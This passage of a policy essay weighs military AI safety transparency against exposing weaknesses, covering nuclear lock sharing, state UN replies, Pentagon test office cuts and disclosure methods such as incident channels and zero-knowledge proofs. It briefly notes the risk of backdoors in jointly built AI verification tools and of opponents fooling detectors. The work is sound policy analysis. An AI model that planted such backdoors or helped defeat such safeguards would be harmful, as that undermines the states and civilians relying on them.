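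The discloser also has more control over what it reveals, because it can choose every line of a safety report, whereas a visiting inspector may notice things that nobody meant to show. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a rival can still infer things a voluntary report leaves out. For instance, a list of trials in snow and mountains suggests where the owner expects to fight.

Preventing accidents is harder than limiting arms in one respect. An arms inspector might learn secrets that the inspection doesn't require, so negotiators can try to design inspections that keep those secrets hidden, as they did with the INF sensor. With a test report, the information that improves safety may be the same information that helps a rival. For example, a state that warns a rival that a detector confuses buses with troop carriers at dusk also reveals that the detector has trouble at dusk. To avoid exposing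 the weakness, the state has to repair it or describe it so generally that the description loses much of its use.

States also differ in how much they have left to reveal. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because outsiders can already learn much about them from the press and other public sources. If a country's newspapers report its drone contracts and its legislature debates their failures, it gives up less by publishing a test procedure than a country that keeps all of this secret. The open country may still resent the exchange if its secretive rival offers only the same kind of document, which the open country may be unable to check.

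### When states reveal secret strengths

States sometimes disclose military secrets for their own advantage. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) discuss "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working if an opponent learns about them. A new tank still works once the enemy has heard of it, but a method for disabling missiles may fail once the enemy fixes the weakness it exploits. Because a method can't deter a rival who doesn't know it exists, the government has to choose between revealing it to deter the rival now and keeping it secret for use in a war.

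"Conceal or Reveal?", by Brendan Green and Austin Long, suggests that officials ask whether a military capability is unique and how easily the opponent could counter it, and that they conceal it if it is both unique and easy to counter. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States concealed CANOPY WING, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet military communications, in the early 1980s. The Soviets could probably have closed the gaps it relied on fairly easily.

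A state loses little by revealing a capability that isn't unique if its opponent would be slow to respond. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published its recordings of Soviet air defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. The Soviets could have changed their procedures and encryption, but this would have been expensive, and Green and Long think their air defence forces would have resisted the upheaval.

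A leak can take away a military advantage, as happened with submarine tracking. During the 1960s the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring exposed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the rival may struggle to counter. This resembles the comparison of losses. Losing a capability does less harm if the owner can replace it, which lowers L, and a slow or poor response by the rival lowers V. But the benefit in their cases is political influence, not fewer accidents, which limits how far the cases apply here. A government can impress a rival by revealing a strength, but seldom by admitting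 a weakness, such as a detector that fails in snow. Disclosures for safety will therefore often include weaknesses that disclosures for deterrence would omit.

A military can reveal a capability without revealing everything about it. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article for the scholarly forum H-Diplo, gives the example of a navy that announces the range of its new anti-ship missile but keeps the technical data secret. A military could similarly announce a safety measure, such as drones that won't fire after losing contact with an operator, without explaining how the software works. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in action because its crews never practise with it in realistic conditions. This lack of practice is also a safety problem, since the crew may not recognise a malfunction.

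Green and Long also recommend deception as a way to gain influence without losing an advantage. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false information about how the aircraft worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Deception would be risky when the goal is to prevent accidents, because a rival that discovered the false details would have more reason to doubt the government's explanation of a mistaken strike.

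Secrecy inside a government can also make it harder to compare losses. Green and Long describe American programmes so restricted that very few officials, usually senior and busy ones, know about all of them. An official may know that disclosing a sensor would reassure a rival, but not that a secret weapon depends on it. The weapon's designers may not know why anyone wants the disclosure, so each could make a decision that is reasonable given the incomplete information they have.

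### Nuclear locks

Nuclear weapons offer a closer test, because rivals have considered giving each other safety technology. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A state benefits if its enemies have these locks, since an unauthorised launch of an enemy's weapon could kill its people. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four US decisions about sharing this technology.

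| Other state | Kind of lock | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

The first decision came during a hostile period that included the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. The United States could still share the basic lock because early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both sides also recognised the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation.

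A basic lock is a coded switch that interrupts the circuit that arms the weapon. An engineer can explain this to the other side, which can then design a switch for its own circuit, without either side describing its warhead. However, a thief with time and tools might cut around such a lock.

A complex lock prevents this because it is built into the weapon, among components that a thief can't reach or replace without disabling the warhead. To teach another country how to build in such a lock, its designers would have to discuss which components matter, the order in which they operate and what happens when one fails. Those details describe the weapon as well as the lock, and might suggest how to defeat the locks on American warheads. The other country would also have to reveal its own weapon design if it wanted advice that fits it.

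Another reason for the recipient to be careful is that a lock designed by a rival might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI, where a state could put a backdoor into jointly developed tools for checking compliance. They suggest developing such tools openly and paying people to find flaws, which would be much harder to do with a component of a nuclear warhead.

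Written instructions aren't enough for complex technology. Some knowledge, such as how to recognise a bad part or which shortcut ruins a test, is hard to write down, and engineers learn it by working together. Regular meetings also show them what the other side already knows, so they can help without revealing more than necessary. After several years of harmless exchanges, governments have better grounds for allowing a more sensitive one. Ding explains the Russian case by this kind of contact, which American and Russian nuclear specialists developed after the Cold War.

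China's experience with the United States suggests that contact alone may not be enough for rivals to accept exposure in return for safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recounts that the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. The United States led in all these fields, and China, which had started late, was eager to learn. But working together on power stations didn't lead them to cooperate on complex warhead locks.

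Hecker's description suggests another possible explanation for Ding's pattern. Russia had inherited a vast and mature arsenal, so its designers would probably have learned little about building weapons from the details of an American lock. China and Pakistan had more to learn, so the added value in the loss comparison was larger for them. The United States also had an unusually strong reason to help Russia in the 1990s, because the Soviet collapse had raised fears about the security of Russia's weapons. Four decisions by one country are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of contact between engineers.

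The cases fit the view that accident prevention needs less inspection than arms control. The United States could benefit from sharing the basic lock without checking that Soviet engineers had installed it. The information it shared was mainly about a remedy, not American weaknesses. An AI developer is in a similar position when it explains how to make a detector flag unfamiliar images for review, but not when it publishes a list of images that its own detector gets wrong.

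States can also encourage one another to look for faults without exchanging technology. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, has spent five years promoting independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, and took the idea to Beijing. A government can carry out such a review itself and keep the findings secret. NTI also helps to organise an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security between American and Chinese experts, which has met several times since 2018. According to Thorpe, these meetings help the two countries manage risks and deepen technical cooperation even when official channels are closed.

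### Which AI safety methods are like the basic lock?

A method resembles the basic lock if a rival's engineers can use it without either side describing a particular system. It resembles the complex lock if the explanation requires details of the model, its data or its sensors. Applied to the border state's drones, that test gives these results:

| Safety method | What the border state must reveal | Closer to |
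|---|---|---|
| A rule that a drone returns home when it loses contact | The rule, which an opponent could trigger by jamming | The basic lock |
| A common definition of an AI accident | Nothing about its own systems | The basic lock |
| A general list of conditions to test | The conditions, without scores | The basic lock |
| A tool for checking claims about a model | Anything from almost nothing to details of its computers | Either, depending on the design |
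| A monitor trained to catch one detector's errors | That detector's outputs and blind spots | The complex lock |
| Joint trials of a detector in service | Its results, and possibly the model itself | The complex lock |

Bucknall and colleagues draw a similar distinction in civilian and government research on AI safety. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or allow sabotage. They judge that cooperation is easier on shared protocols and methods for verifying claims than on evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the risks. Their favourable view of protocols is persuasive for military AI too, because a protocol usually consists of what both sides already know.

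How much verification exposes depends on the method. A tool that confirms what data a model was trained on without revealing the data would expose little, but an inspector sent to count the chips in a data centre might also notice its security systems. The INF negotiators faced the same choice between a sensor that measures one thing and an inspector who can look around.

Evaluations also vary in how much they reveal. Two governments can test a chatbot for bias together without risking military secrets, but testing how well a model attacks computer networks may require knowledge of real networks and their weaknesses. An evaluation can also include instructions for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling language models to "think step by step", a simple instruction that greatly improved their results on many tasks. A rival that received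 a better technique of this kind could use it to strengthen its own systems.

Horowitz and Scharre stress that some safety methods also make a rival's weapons more effective. The basic nuclear lock avoided this problem because it restricted who could use a weapon but didn't make the explosion any larger. The closest equivalents in AI are limits placed around a model, such as a boundary that a drone can't cross or a requirement for human approval. Engineers can explain these limits without discussing how the model recognises a truck.

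Many other safety properties don't come as separate parts. The border detector's ability to distinguish buses from troop carriers depends on the same weights as its ability to find troop carriers, so the owner can't share the first ability separately, as an engineer might share the plan for a switch. The owner can describe the training method, but if the improvement came mostly from its own footage, the rival would need similar footage to get the same result.

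AI has one advantage over nuclear weapons in that researchers publish much of the work on making models safer. A government that shares a known method therefore tells its rival little that it couldn't already read. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers also collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety. But that contact is mostly between academics, while the people who know how a military detector fails work for armed forces and their contractors. Exchanging complex methods would depend on those engineers getting to know one another, which, judging by the Russian example, takes years of routine work on less sensitive problems.

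## What do governments disclose now, and why do they withhold the rest?

Governments publish a lot about how they intend to use military AI but much less about how well it works. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) collects the views of 31 states, including Britain, China, Israel and Ukraine. It contains no American reply, although late replies appear separately, according to a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The table combines the replies with other official documents.

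| State | Principles and policies | Testing | Results for named systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethical principles for AI; a directive on autonomous weapons | General requirements | Annual summaries for weapons of all kinds |
| United Kingdom | A defence AI strategy and ethical principles | Instructions to staff on applying the principles | None in its UN reply |
| China | A 2021 position paper and a 2023 initiative | A proposal to set up a testing system | None in its UN reply |
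| Israel | Support for the US-led Political Declaration | A recommendation that states carry out legal reviews | None in its UN reply |
| Ukraine | Support for several international declarations | Nothing in its UN reply | None in its UN reply |

The American directive, 3000.09, shows how much a state can reveal about testing without giving results. The January 2023 version requires realistic trials of autonomous weapons, including trials against an enemy who adapts. A rival can learn from this that American testers try out countermeasures, but not which ones worked. The directive also requires senior officials to approve some kinds of weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

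Britain's equivalent, a November 2024 document on dependable AI, tells Ministry of Defence staff how to put the ethical principles into practice. China proposes a "testing and assessment system" and stricter management for some uses than for others, but doesn't describe how its own forces test AI. Ukraine warns that hastily adding immature AI to weapons could increase civilian casualties, especially if the AI is bad at identifying targets. It doesn't mention whether its own drones have had this problem.

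France goes a little further by naming systems. One of them, Oreille d'or, sorts large amounts of recorded sound so that operators can focus on the signals that matter. France doesn't disclose how often it discards a signal it should have kept. An opponent could probably have guessed that a modern military uses such software, so revealing the system's name and purpose would do little to help an attack, but it gives legislators a specific system to ask about.

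Accident reports are even rarer. Britain, China, Israel and Ukraine describe no accidents of their own in their replies, although Britain warns that malfunctioning AI could cause accidents and escalation. The summaries of the Patriot shootdowns are more informative than anything in the four replies, but they concern a system with no machine learning.

### Legal reviews of weapons

Austria points out in its reply that states must check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this check but doesn't require states to publish the result. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy and urges other states to review theirs. It keeps its reviews private.

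A full review could help an opponent. Before approving the imaginary border detector for use in targeting, a lawyer would need to know how often and in what conditions it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, so the review would contain the same figures as the test report. Even a short summary could expose a weakness if the lawyer had approved the detector on condition that nobody used it at dusk.

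But much of a review is legal reasoning, which wouldn't help anyone deceive a detector. Switzerland warns in its reply that developers could build overly permissive readings of the law into a system, for example by widening the definition of a lawful target. If a review accepted such a reading, publishing that part might cause a scandal or a lawsuit, but it wouldn't help anyone avoid detection. The fear that opponents will exploit a review is therefore a reason to withhold its technical evidence, but a poor reason to withhold all of it.

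Secrecy also makes it hard for states to learn from one another. France thinks lawyers will have to adapt the methods of weapons reviews to AI. If states keep their reviews private, a small state that has never reviewed a machine-learning system can't find out how an experienced state did it, or whether that state has changed its methods.

### The Pentagon's test reports

The United States has published more about the performance of named weapons than the other four states disclose in their replies. Most of this comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the independent test office whose old reports the Pentagon took off its website in July 2026. The office's annual report for 2024 ran to 498 pages, according to CBS News. With its fiscal 2021 report, the office also began producing a second edition for Congress and officials, with information that is unclassified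 but too sensitive to publish.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, lists the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office. These add up to 89 before the cuts, 30 just afterwards and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126.

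The office also oversaw fewer programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programmes dropped, including the operational testing of the Army's new rifle. GAO's net figure is 92, presumably because the office added a few. POGO blames the staff cuts, but GAO found that several factors contributed. The office went from about three programmes per post, when it had 89 posts, to nearly six per post with 30.

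Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could still produce its annual report. The office published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but the report may rest on less evidence than earlier ones. GAO found that some staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

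An undocumented fault is worse for the owner than a documented one kept secret. If testers find that the border detector fails in snow, the owner can repair it or ground it in winter, even if the report stays secret. If nobody runs the trial, the owner doesn't know about the fault, and the rival may discover it first by noticing which of its convoys get through.

This could matter a lot for military AI, because new software and drones are well suited to the Pentagon's faster buying routes. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts on one of these routes, the "middle tier of acquisition". The office's own staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

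Hegseth's stated reasons for the cuts were speed and cost, not secrecy. He expected to save $300 million a year, and in his order he accused the office of "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Former defence officials told the magazine that he risked losing independent oversight. So a government may publish less about a weapon's performance because it tests the weapon less, rather than because it wants to hide the results.

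### What states have promised one another

The UN collected its replies under General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which asked states about military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Several of them favour transparency, but in forms that leave each state free to decide what to reveal:

- Indonesia wants states to share their policies, their lessons and also their military AI capabilities, the last "where appropriate".
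- Pakistan proposes a UN catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on "voluntary information" from member states. It suggests that a UN register of military uses might follow later.
- Norway encourages states to publish their strategies and policy documents.
- Britain suggests "transparency mechanisms" to reduce the risk that states misread one another.
- Russia accepts an exchange of information on how states carry out a set of guidelines agreed in 2019. But it objects to discussing whether AI weapons are traceable or explainable, which it considers politicised.

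China, Israel and Ukraine don't mention transparency in their replies. The UN's summary lists transparency as a subject for future talks and records no proposal to require states to disclose technical details.

Several states also describe the danger of attacks on AI without connecting it to disclosure. Britain warns that hostile actors may poison data or corrupt hardware, and a few paragraphs later recommends transparency mechanisms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a submission from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, likewise calls for both strict security and transparent communication. A government can meet both goals if transparency means publishing a strategy, but the goals conflict when somebody asks for a test report. The replies give no guidance on which should then take priority.

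The next attempt was a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its non-binding outcome document, the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, encourages states to share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed at the time. Many of the others found even this too much or had other objections. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry later listed 45 supporters, including Britain and Ukraine but not the United States, China or Israel. More than 60 states had endorsed the previous summit's document, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school.

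The national security qualification lets a government sign without disclosing anything it would rather keep secret, because the government itself decides what is consistent with its security. A clause like this is probably unavoidable, since few militaries would let another state make that decision for them. But a clause that does not require governments to give reasons also lets them withhold information that would be safe to disclose.

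A later resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The resolution called only for an exchange of views and a factual summary for the General Assembly's disarmament committee (UNODA, 2026). *AI in the Military Domain* (GCSP, 2026), an analysis from a Geneva policy centre, concludes that the talks could grow into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together will be an obstacle. None of these texts requires a state to disclose technical details about its systems.

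### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

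A government can promise human involvement without revealing anything about a weapon, but outsiders will find it nearly impossible to check that promise. An officer is involved in the decision whether they spend two seconds or an hour reviewing each target the software proposes, and a rival watching the strikes might not be able to tell how long the review took.

The incident channel could do more to prevent an accidental war. If a drone strikes a bus across the border, the drone's owner could use the channel to say within minutes that nobody ordered the strike and that the other drones are on the ground.

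The public accounts don't specify what counts as an incident, whether the channel covers military systems, or who has to answer and how quickly. Its usefulness will depend on these details. Defence officials who reply within an hour could help in a crisis. If diplomats instead exchange written reports every few months, both sides could learn from accidents, but an explanation of the bus would probably arrive too late to stop a retaliation. Because the channel is between governments, outsiders may never find out whether anybody has used it.

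### Is security a pretext?

Critics of military secrecy suspect that governments often use the enemy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny at home. Egypt's UN reply raises a related suspicion about other states, which claim in their doctrines to keep humans in control of AI. Egypt thinks some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous anyway. Published principles can't settle that doubt, because they are the claims Egypt distrusts.

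Fear of exploitation is one of several reasons to keep a test result secret. A contractor may want to protect its designs from competitors. A state may want to keep its technical lead. Italy writes in its reply that G7 defence ministers want to prevent "malign access, in order to maintain competitive advantage". The result may also embarrass the people responsible for the weapon.

The law treats these reasons differently. Britain's Freedom of Information Act has one exemption for disclosures that would harm defence and another for those that would harm commercial interests, but none for embarrassment. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 (2009) forbids officials to classify information in order to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Officials who want to avoid embarrassment therefore have a motive to cite security instead.

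Outsiders can't read an official's mind, but they can compare what a government withholds with what each reason would lead them to expect.

| Reason | What the government would withhold | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of exploitation | Weaknesses that an enemy could still use | Repaired faults and general test procedures |
| Commercial secrecy | A contractor's designs and methods | How well the product performed |
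| Technical lead | Methods that a rival could copy | Failures that reveal no method |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Poor results and bad decisions | Good results, even sensitive ones |

The British summary of the Tornado inquiry fits the first row well. The Ministry of Defence withheld the computer's criteria for identifying a missile, which an enemy could have imitated, but published failings in training and equipment that were embarrassing and much harder to exploit.

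The Pentagon's removal of its old test reports is harder to explain as a security measure. The department apparently didn't try to separate faults that still exist from those that engineers had repaired. It removed the reports within weeks of GAO's critical audit of the test office, dated June 30. The files also stayed at their old web addresses, so the removal did little to keep them from an enemy. This doesn't prove that the motive was embarrassment, since the timing may be a coincidence and leaving the files in place could have been carelessness.

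Officials can reasonably reply that weapons stay in service for decades, so an old report may describe a fault that nobody has repaired, as with Patriot's encrypted identification system. They can also see secret information that their critics can't, and may know that two facts are dangerous together even though each is harmless alone. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something sensitive that the separate facts don't. But it requires them to identify what the collection reveals, and the Pentagon's public explanation did so only in general terms.

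Selective publication can mislead people even when each decision to withhold is honest. Suppose a military has ten detectors, of which five miss 10% of vehicles and five miss 40%. If it withholds the five bad results because an enemy could exploit them, readers would conclude that its detectors miss 10% on average, when the true figure is 25%. An official who wanted to avoid embarrassment would have withheld the same five, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart until the weak detectors are fixed. After that, an official who feared exploitation would have no reason to keep hiding the results.

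Officials can answer that the public doesn't need to judge their motives, because Congress and the Pentagon's own testers still see what is withheld. GAO's audit partly supports them. The auditors read Hegseth's order, interviewed the test office's staff and published serious criticism without exposing any weapon's weaknesses. But overseeing classified programmes takes staff and secure workspace. GAO also raised the question of whether the test office needs more of that workspace, and the office had about half as many authorised posts in January 2026 as before the cuts. The Pentagon therefore weakened the office that does much of its internal scrutiny, then asked the public to rely more on that scrutiny.

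## Can safety information be shared without exposing weaknesses?

A defence ministry could share some safety information without publishing a full test report. It could describe its tests without the scores, promise how its drones will behave, tell a few people now and others later, or prove a result mathematically without handing over the model. Each option withholds some information from attackers, but it also gives outsiders less evidence for judging the system's safety.

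### Publishing procedures but not results

Under the CNAS proposal to publish test procedures but not results, the border state might list the conditions that a trial of its vehicle detector must cover and how many vehicles the trial needs. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop of AI companies and academics on such measures, suggests disclosing even less. A state could publish only the minimum performance it requires, name the officials who must approve a system, or define which capabilities need extra approval.

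Publishing a minimum standard can help a system's owner. If the border state announces that its detector must find at least 80% of vehicles in every listed condition, its rival learns that hiding under trees should fail at least four times in five. The detector in the earlier example, which missed 40% of vehicles under trees, would not meet that standard. The border state would have to repair it, ground it or publicly lower the standard.

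An opponent can also see which conditions a list of tests leaves out, such as fog, but states can make these omissions less revealing. If many states adopt one international list, as CNAS also suggests, a missing condition reveals little about any one country's detector. Or a state can call its list a minimum and run extra tests in secret, so a rival can't tell whether it tested in fog.

Giving another state a reason to believe the document is harder. In the earlier example of competitive testing, a state tested fully only if it put the chance that its rival was rushing below 40%. Suppose its estimate starts at 60%, and that 90% of careful states publish their procedures but so do 60% of rushing ones, because writing a document takes little effort. Publication then lowers the estimate only to 50%, which is still above the threshold. If the rival instead invites observers to a trial that 90%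 of careful states but only 10% of rushing ones could stage convincingly, a convincing trial lowers the estimate to 14%.

Observers would learn more than readers of a document, so the system's owner would have to withhold scores and video from them. A rival can also look for evidence that is expensive to fake, such as test ranges, budgets and staff. The Pentagon's cuts to its test office, for instance, make its strict testing directive less reassuring.

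### Agreeing on behaviour instead of code

States use confidence-building measures, such as notifying each other of exercises, to lower the risk of unintended conflict. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) cites a UN expert group's distinction between measures that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour. The distinction is useful for AI because a rival can't see a drone's software but can see whether the drone crosses a border.

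Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships. They also point to prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers stopped and seized other ships. Captains at sea acted largely on their own, so governments relied on rules everyone knew in advance.

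Suppose the border state and its rival agree that their drones will stay on their own side, keep 500 metres from foreign aircraft and never fire first. Neither side has to reveal anything about its model. If the rival then observes 200 encounters with the border state's drones and sees no violations, it can be 95% confident that they break the rules in fewer than 1.5% of similar encounters. But a record from summer afternoons is poor evidence of how the drones will behave at dusk in winter, and a software update can change their behaviour suddenly.

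Predictable behaviour can also help an opponent. If the border state's camera has to be within 400 metres to recognise a truck, the 500-metre rule creates a blind spot wherever the rival puts an aircraft. The rival could hover a few cheap drones over its convoy, and the surveillance drone would stay too far away to recognise the trucks. The rival needs at least a rough idea of the camera's range to use the rule this way, so publishing the rule makes it more important to keep that range secret.

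Rules that forbid a harmful act are usually harder to exploit than rules that require a specific response. A drone that must not fire first can still follow a convoy, climb for a better view or alert a patrol. But if a drone must turn away whenever an aircraft approaches, opponents can steer it by flying aircraft towards it.

States must also want to keep the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules hurt whoever breaks them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Prize law failed this test in the First World War because submarines had to surface to comply, which made them easy targets. A rule about the distance between drones might likewise last through a tense peace but collapse as soon as war began.

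Puscas lists deception and selective compliance among the common failures of such measures. But the measures can also be surprisingly durable. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (2024) that Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches after invading Ukraine.

CNAS suggests that states could mark autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals, or keep them out of agreed areas. Marks would show an opponent which craft to try to fool, and could mislead if a craft switched modes. Keeping craft out of agreed areas reveals almost nothing technical, but states are least likely to agree on the disputed areas where the risk is greatest, and a rival could move its convoys through any area the drones avoid.

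### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

Software companies use a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure to release dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, and the two usually agree on a publication date, often 45 or 90 days away. The maker writes a patch, users install it, and the finder publishes the details so others can learn from them. If the maker does nothing, the finder may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

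A military could do the same with a detector, but it shouldn't treat retraining as a patch, because a retrained model may keep the flaw. Suppose the border detector mistakes buses for troop carriers at dusk because it relies on a long, dark outline. After retraining on a few hundred pictures of local buses at dusk, it may learn to recognise those buses but still rely on the outline. It would then pass the old test but mistake a lorry with a long trailer for a troop carrier. If the military has published the flaw by then, opponents have an accurate description of a weakness that still exists.

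Before publishing, the owner should therefore try to recreate the failure with other vehicles, backgrounds and lighting, preferably using testers who didn't work on the repair. Musser and colleagues write that when organisations adapt one central model in different ways, attacks and repairs may not carry over to every version. An ally that has retrained the detector on desert footage may need its own repair, so the safe publication date depends on when the last ally finishes repairing its version.

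Telling allies early also creates a risk of leaks. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the report in any month.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in one month | Chance of a leak in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 22% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |

Repairing a weakness quickly protects against leaks about as well as limiting how many people know about it. The system's owner can also give most users an instruction, such as "don't rely on the detector at dusk", and explain the reason only to the engineers who have to fix the problem. A spy who saw the instruction would still get a clue to the weakness, but wouldn't learn the camera settings or error rates.

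A trusted third party could examine the detector on behalf of a rival. Shoker and colleagues (2023) list protections that other industries use when they share information about incidents, including encryption, access controls and confidentiality agreements. But an organisation that stored fault reports from several militaries would be a target for intelligence services. It would be safer for its experts to work on the owner's premises and leave with only a conclusion. The rival would then have to trust the experts without seeing their evidence.

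### Incident reports without the technical detail

An accident report can exist in several versions. If the border state's drone strikes a bus by mistake, the state could prepare three.

| Version | Contents | Recipient and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The strike was an error, and the other drones are on the ground | The rival, within the hour |
| Summary | The detector mistook a bus for a troop carrier in poor light; the owner has retrained it and added a human check | The public, after the repair |
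| Full report | Light levels, camera settings, the detector's scores and the gap in its training data | Allies with similar detectors, as soon as possible |

The notice could go through a channel like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026. Such a channel helps only if the other side answers, and Shoker and colleagues (2023) note that the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary during the February 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon.

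The summary contains enough for another military to test its own detector on buses in poor light. But an opponent may be able to restore some of the missing detail, since it knows where and when the strike happened, can look up the time of sunset, and may have the wreck. Removing the name of the drone's owner would rarely help, because few states fly such drones in any one place.

Some safety lessons are easier than others to share without exposing weaknesses. Shoker and colleagues (2023) cite the 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to the collision. A navy can warn others about confusing controls without describing its sensors or weapons. When an accident happens because a model fails to recognise something, it is much harder to warn others without revealing that weakness.

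The workshop did not settle what counts as an incident or how to verify that reports are accurate. Musser and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about AI flaws, since it is hard to distinguish an attack on face recognition from someone wearing sunglasses. If two states use different definitions, one may report every missed truck and the other only fatal strikes, and the first will look more dangerous.

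Shoker and colleagues (2024) also argue for disclosing flaws before an accident, because a state that has already admitted a flaw is more believable when it later claims that the flaw caused an incident. The argument is persuasive, but it works best for flaws the state hasn't repaired, which are the ones an opponent can still exploit.

### Joint tests on models that neither side uses

Two rivals could instead study a detector that neither has deployed. Their engineers would photograph vehicles in rain, snow and poor light, look for the detector's failures and compare methods. Shoker and colleagues (2023) point to a cybersecurity precedent, the Locked Shields exercise, which brought together over 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. But those countries were mostly friendly, and the workshop's participants warned that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

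Joint tests would help engineers agree on which failures matter and how to look for them, but would not show that either side's own detector is safe. They could also produce attacks that work outside the exercise. If the border state built its detector from the same public model that the teams study, a pattern that fools the model may also fool the detector. The two sides should therefore pick a model that neither has used as a starting point, but ruling out a model may require a state to hint at what it does use. A neutral organiser could avoid this by training a new model for the tests.

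The participants would also reveal how good they are at finding weaknesses. Each side would probably keep its best attacks to itself, so a model that survived the exercise might still be easy to fool.

Shoker and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that states exchange the results of tests on their own models. They argue that this would make it clearer what a model can do, with less risk of revealing how its makers built it. For a vehicle detector, however, an opponent could use the test results more easily than details of how the model was built.

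### Proving a result without revealing the model

Suppose the border state wants its rival to believe that the detector rarely mistakes buses for troop carriers. It could start with a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it. A program called a hash function makes the fingerprint by turning the file of weights into a short string. Changing one weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes the owner as "bound to a specific value while keeping it hidden". The owner should also mix in a secret random number, or a rival could fingerprint well-known public models and look for a match.

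The owner then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file that shows the committed model passed a test without revealing its weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the method to language models, the proof shows that the committed weights, used in the declared architecture, earn the stated score on a specific public test set.

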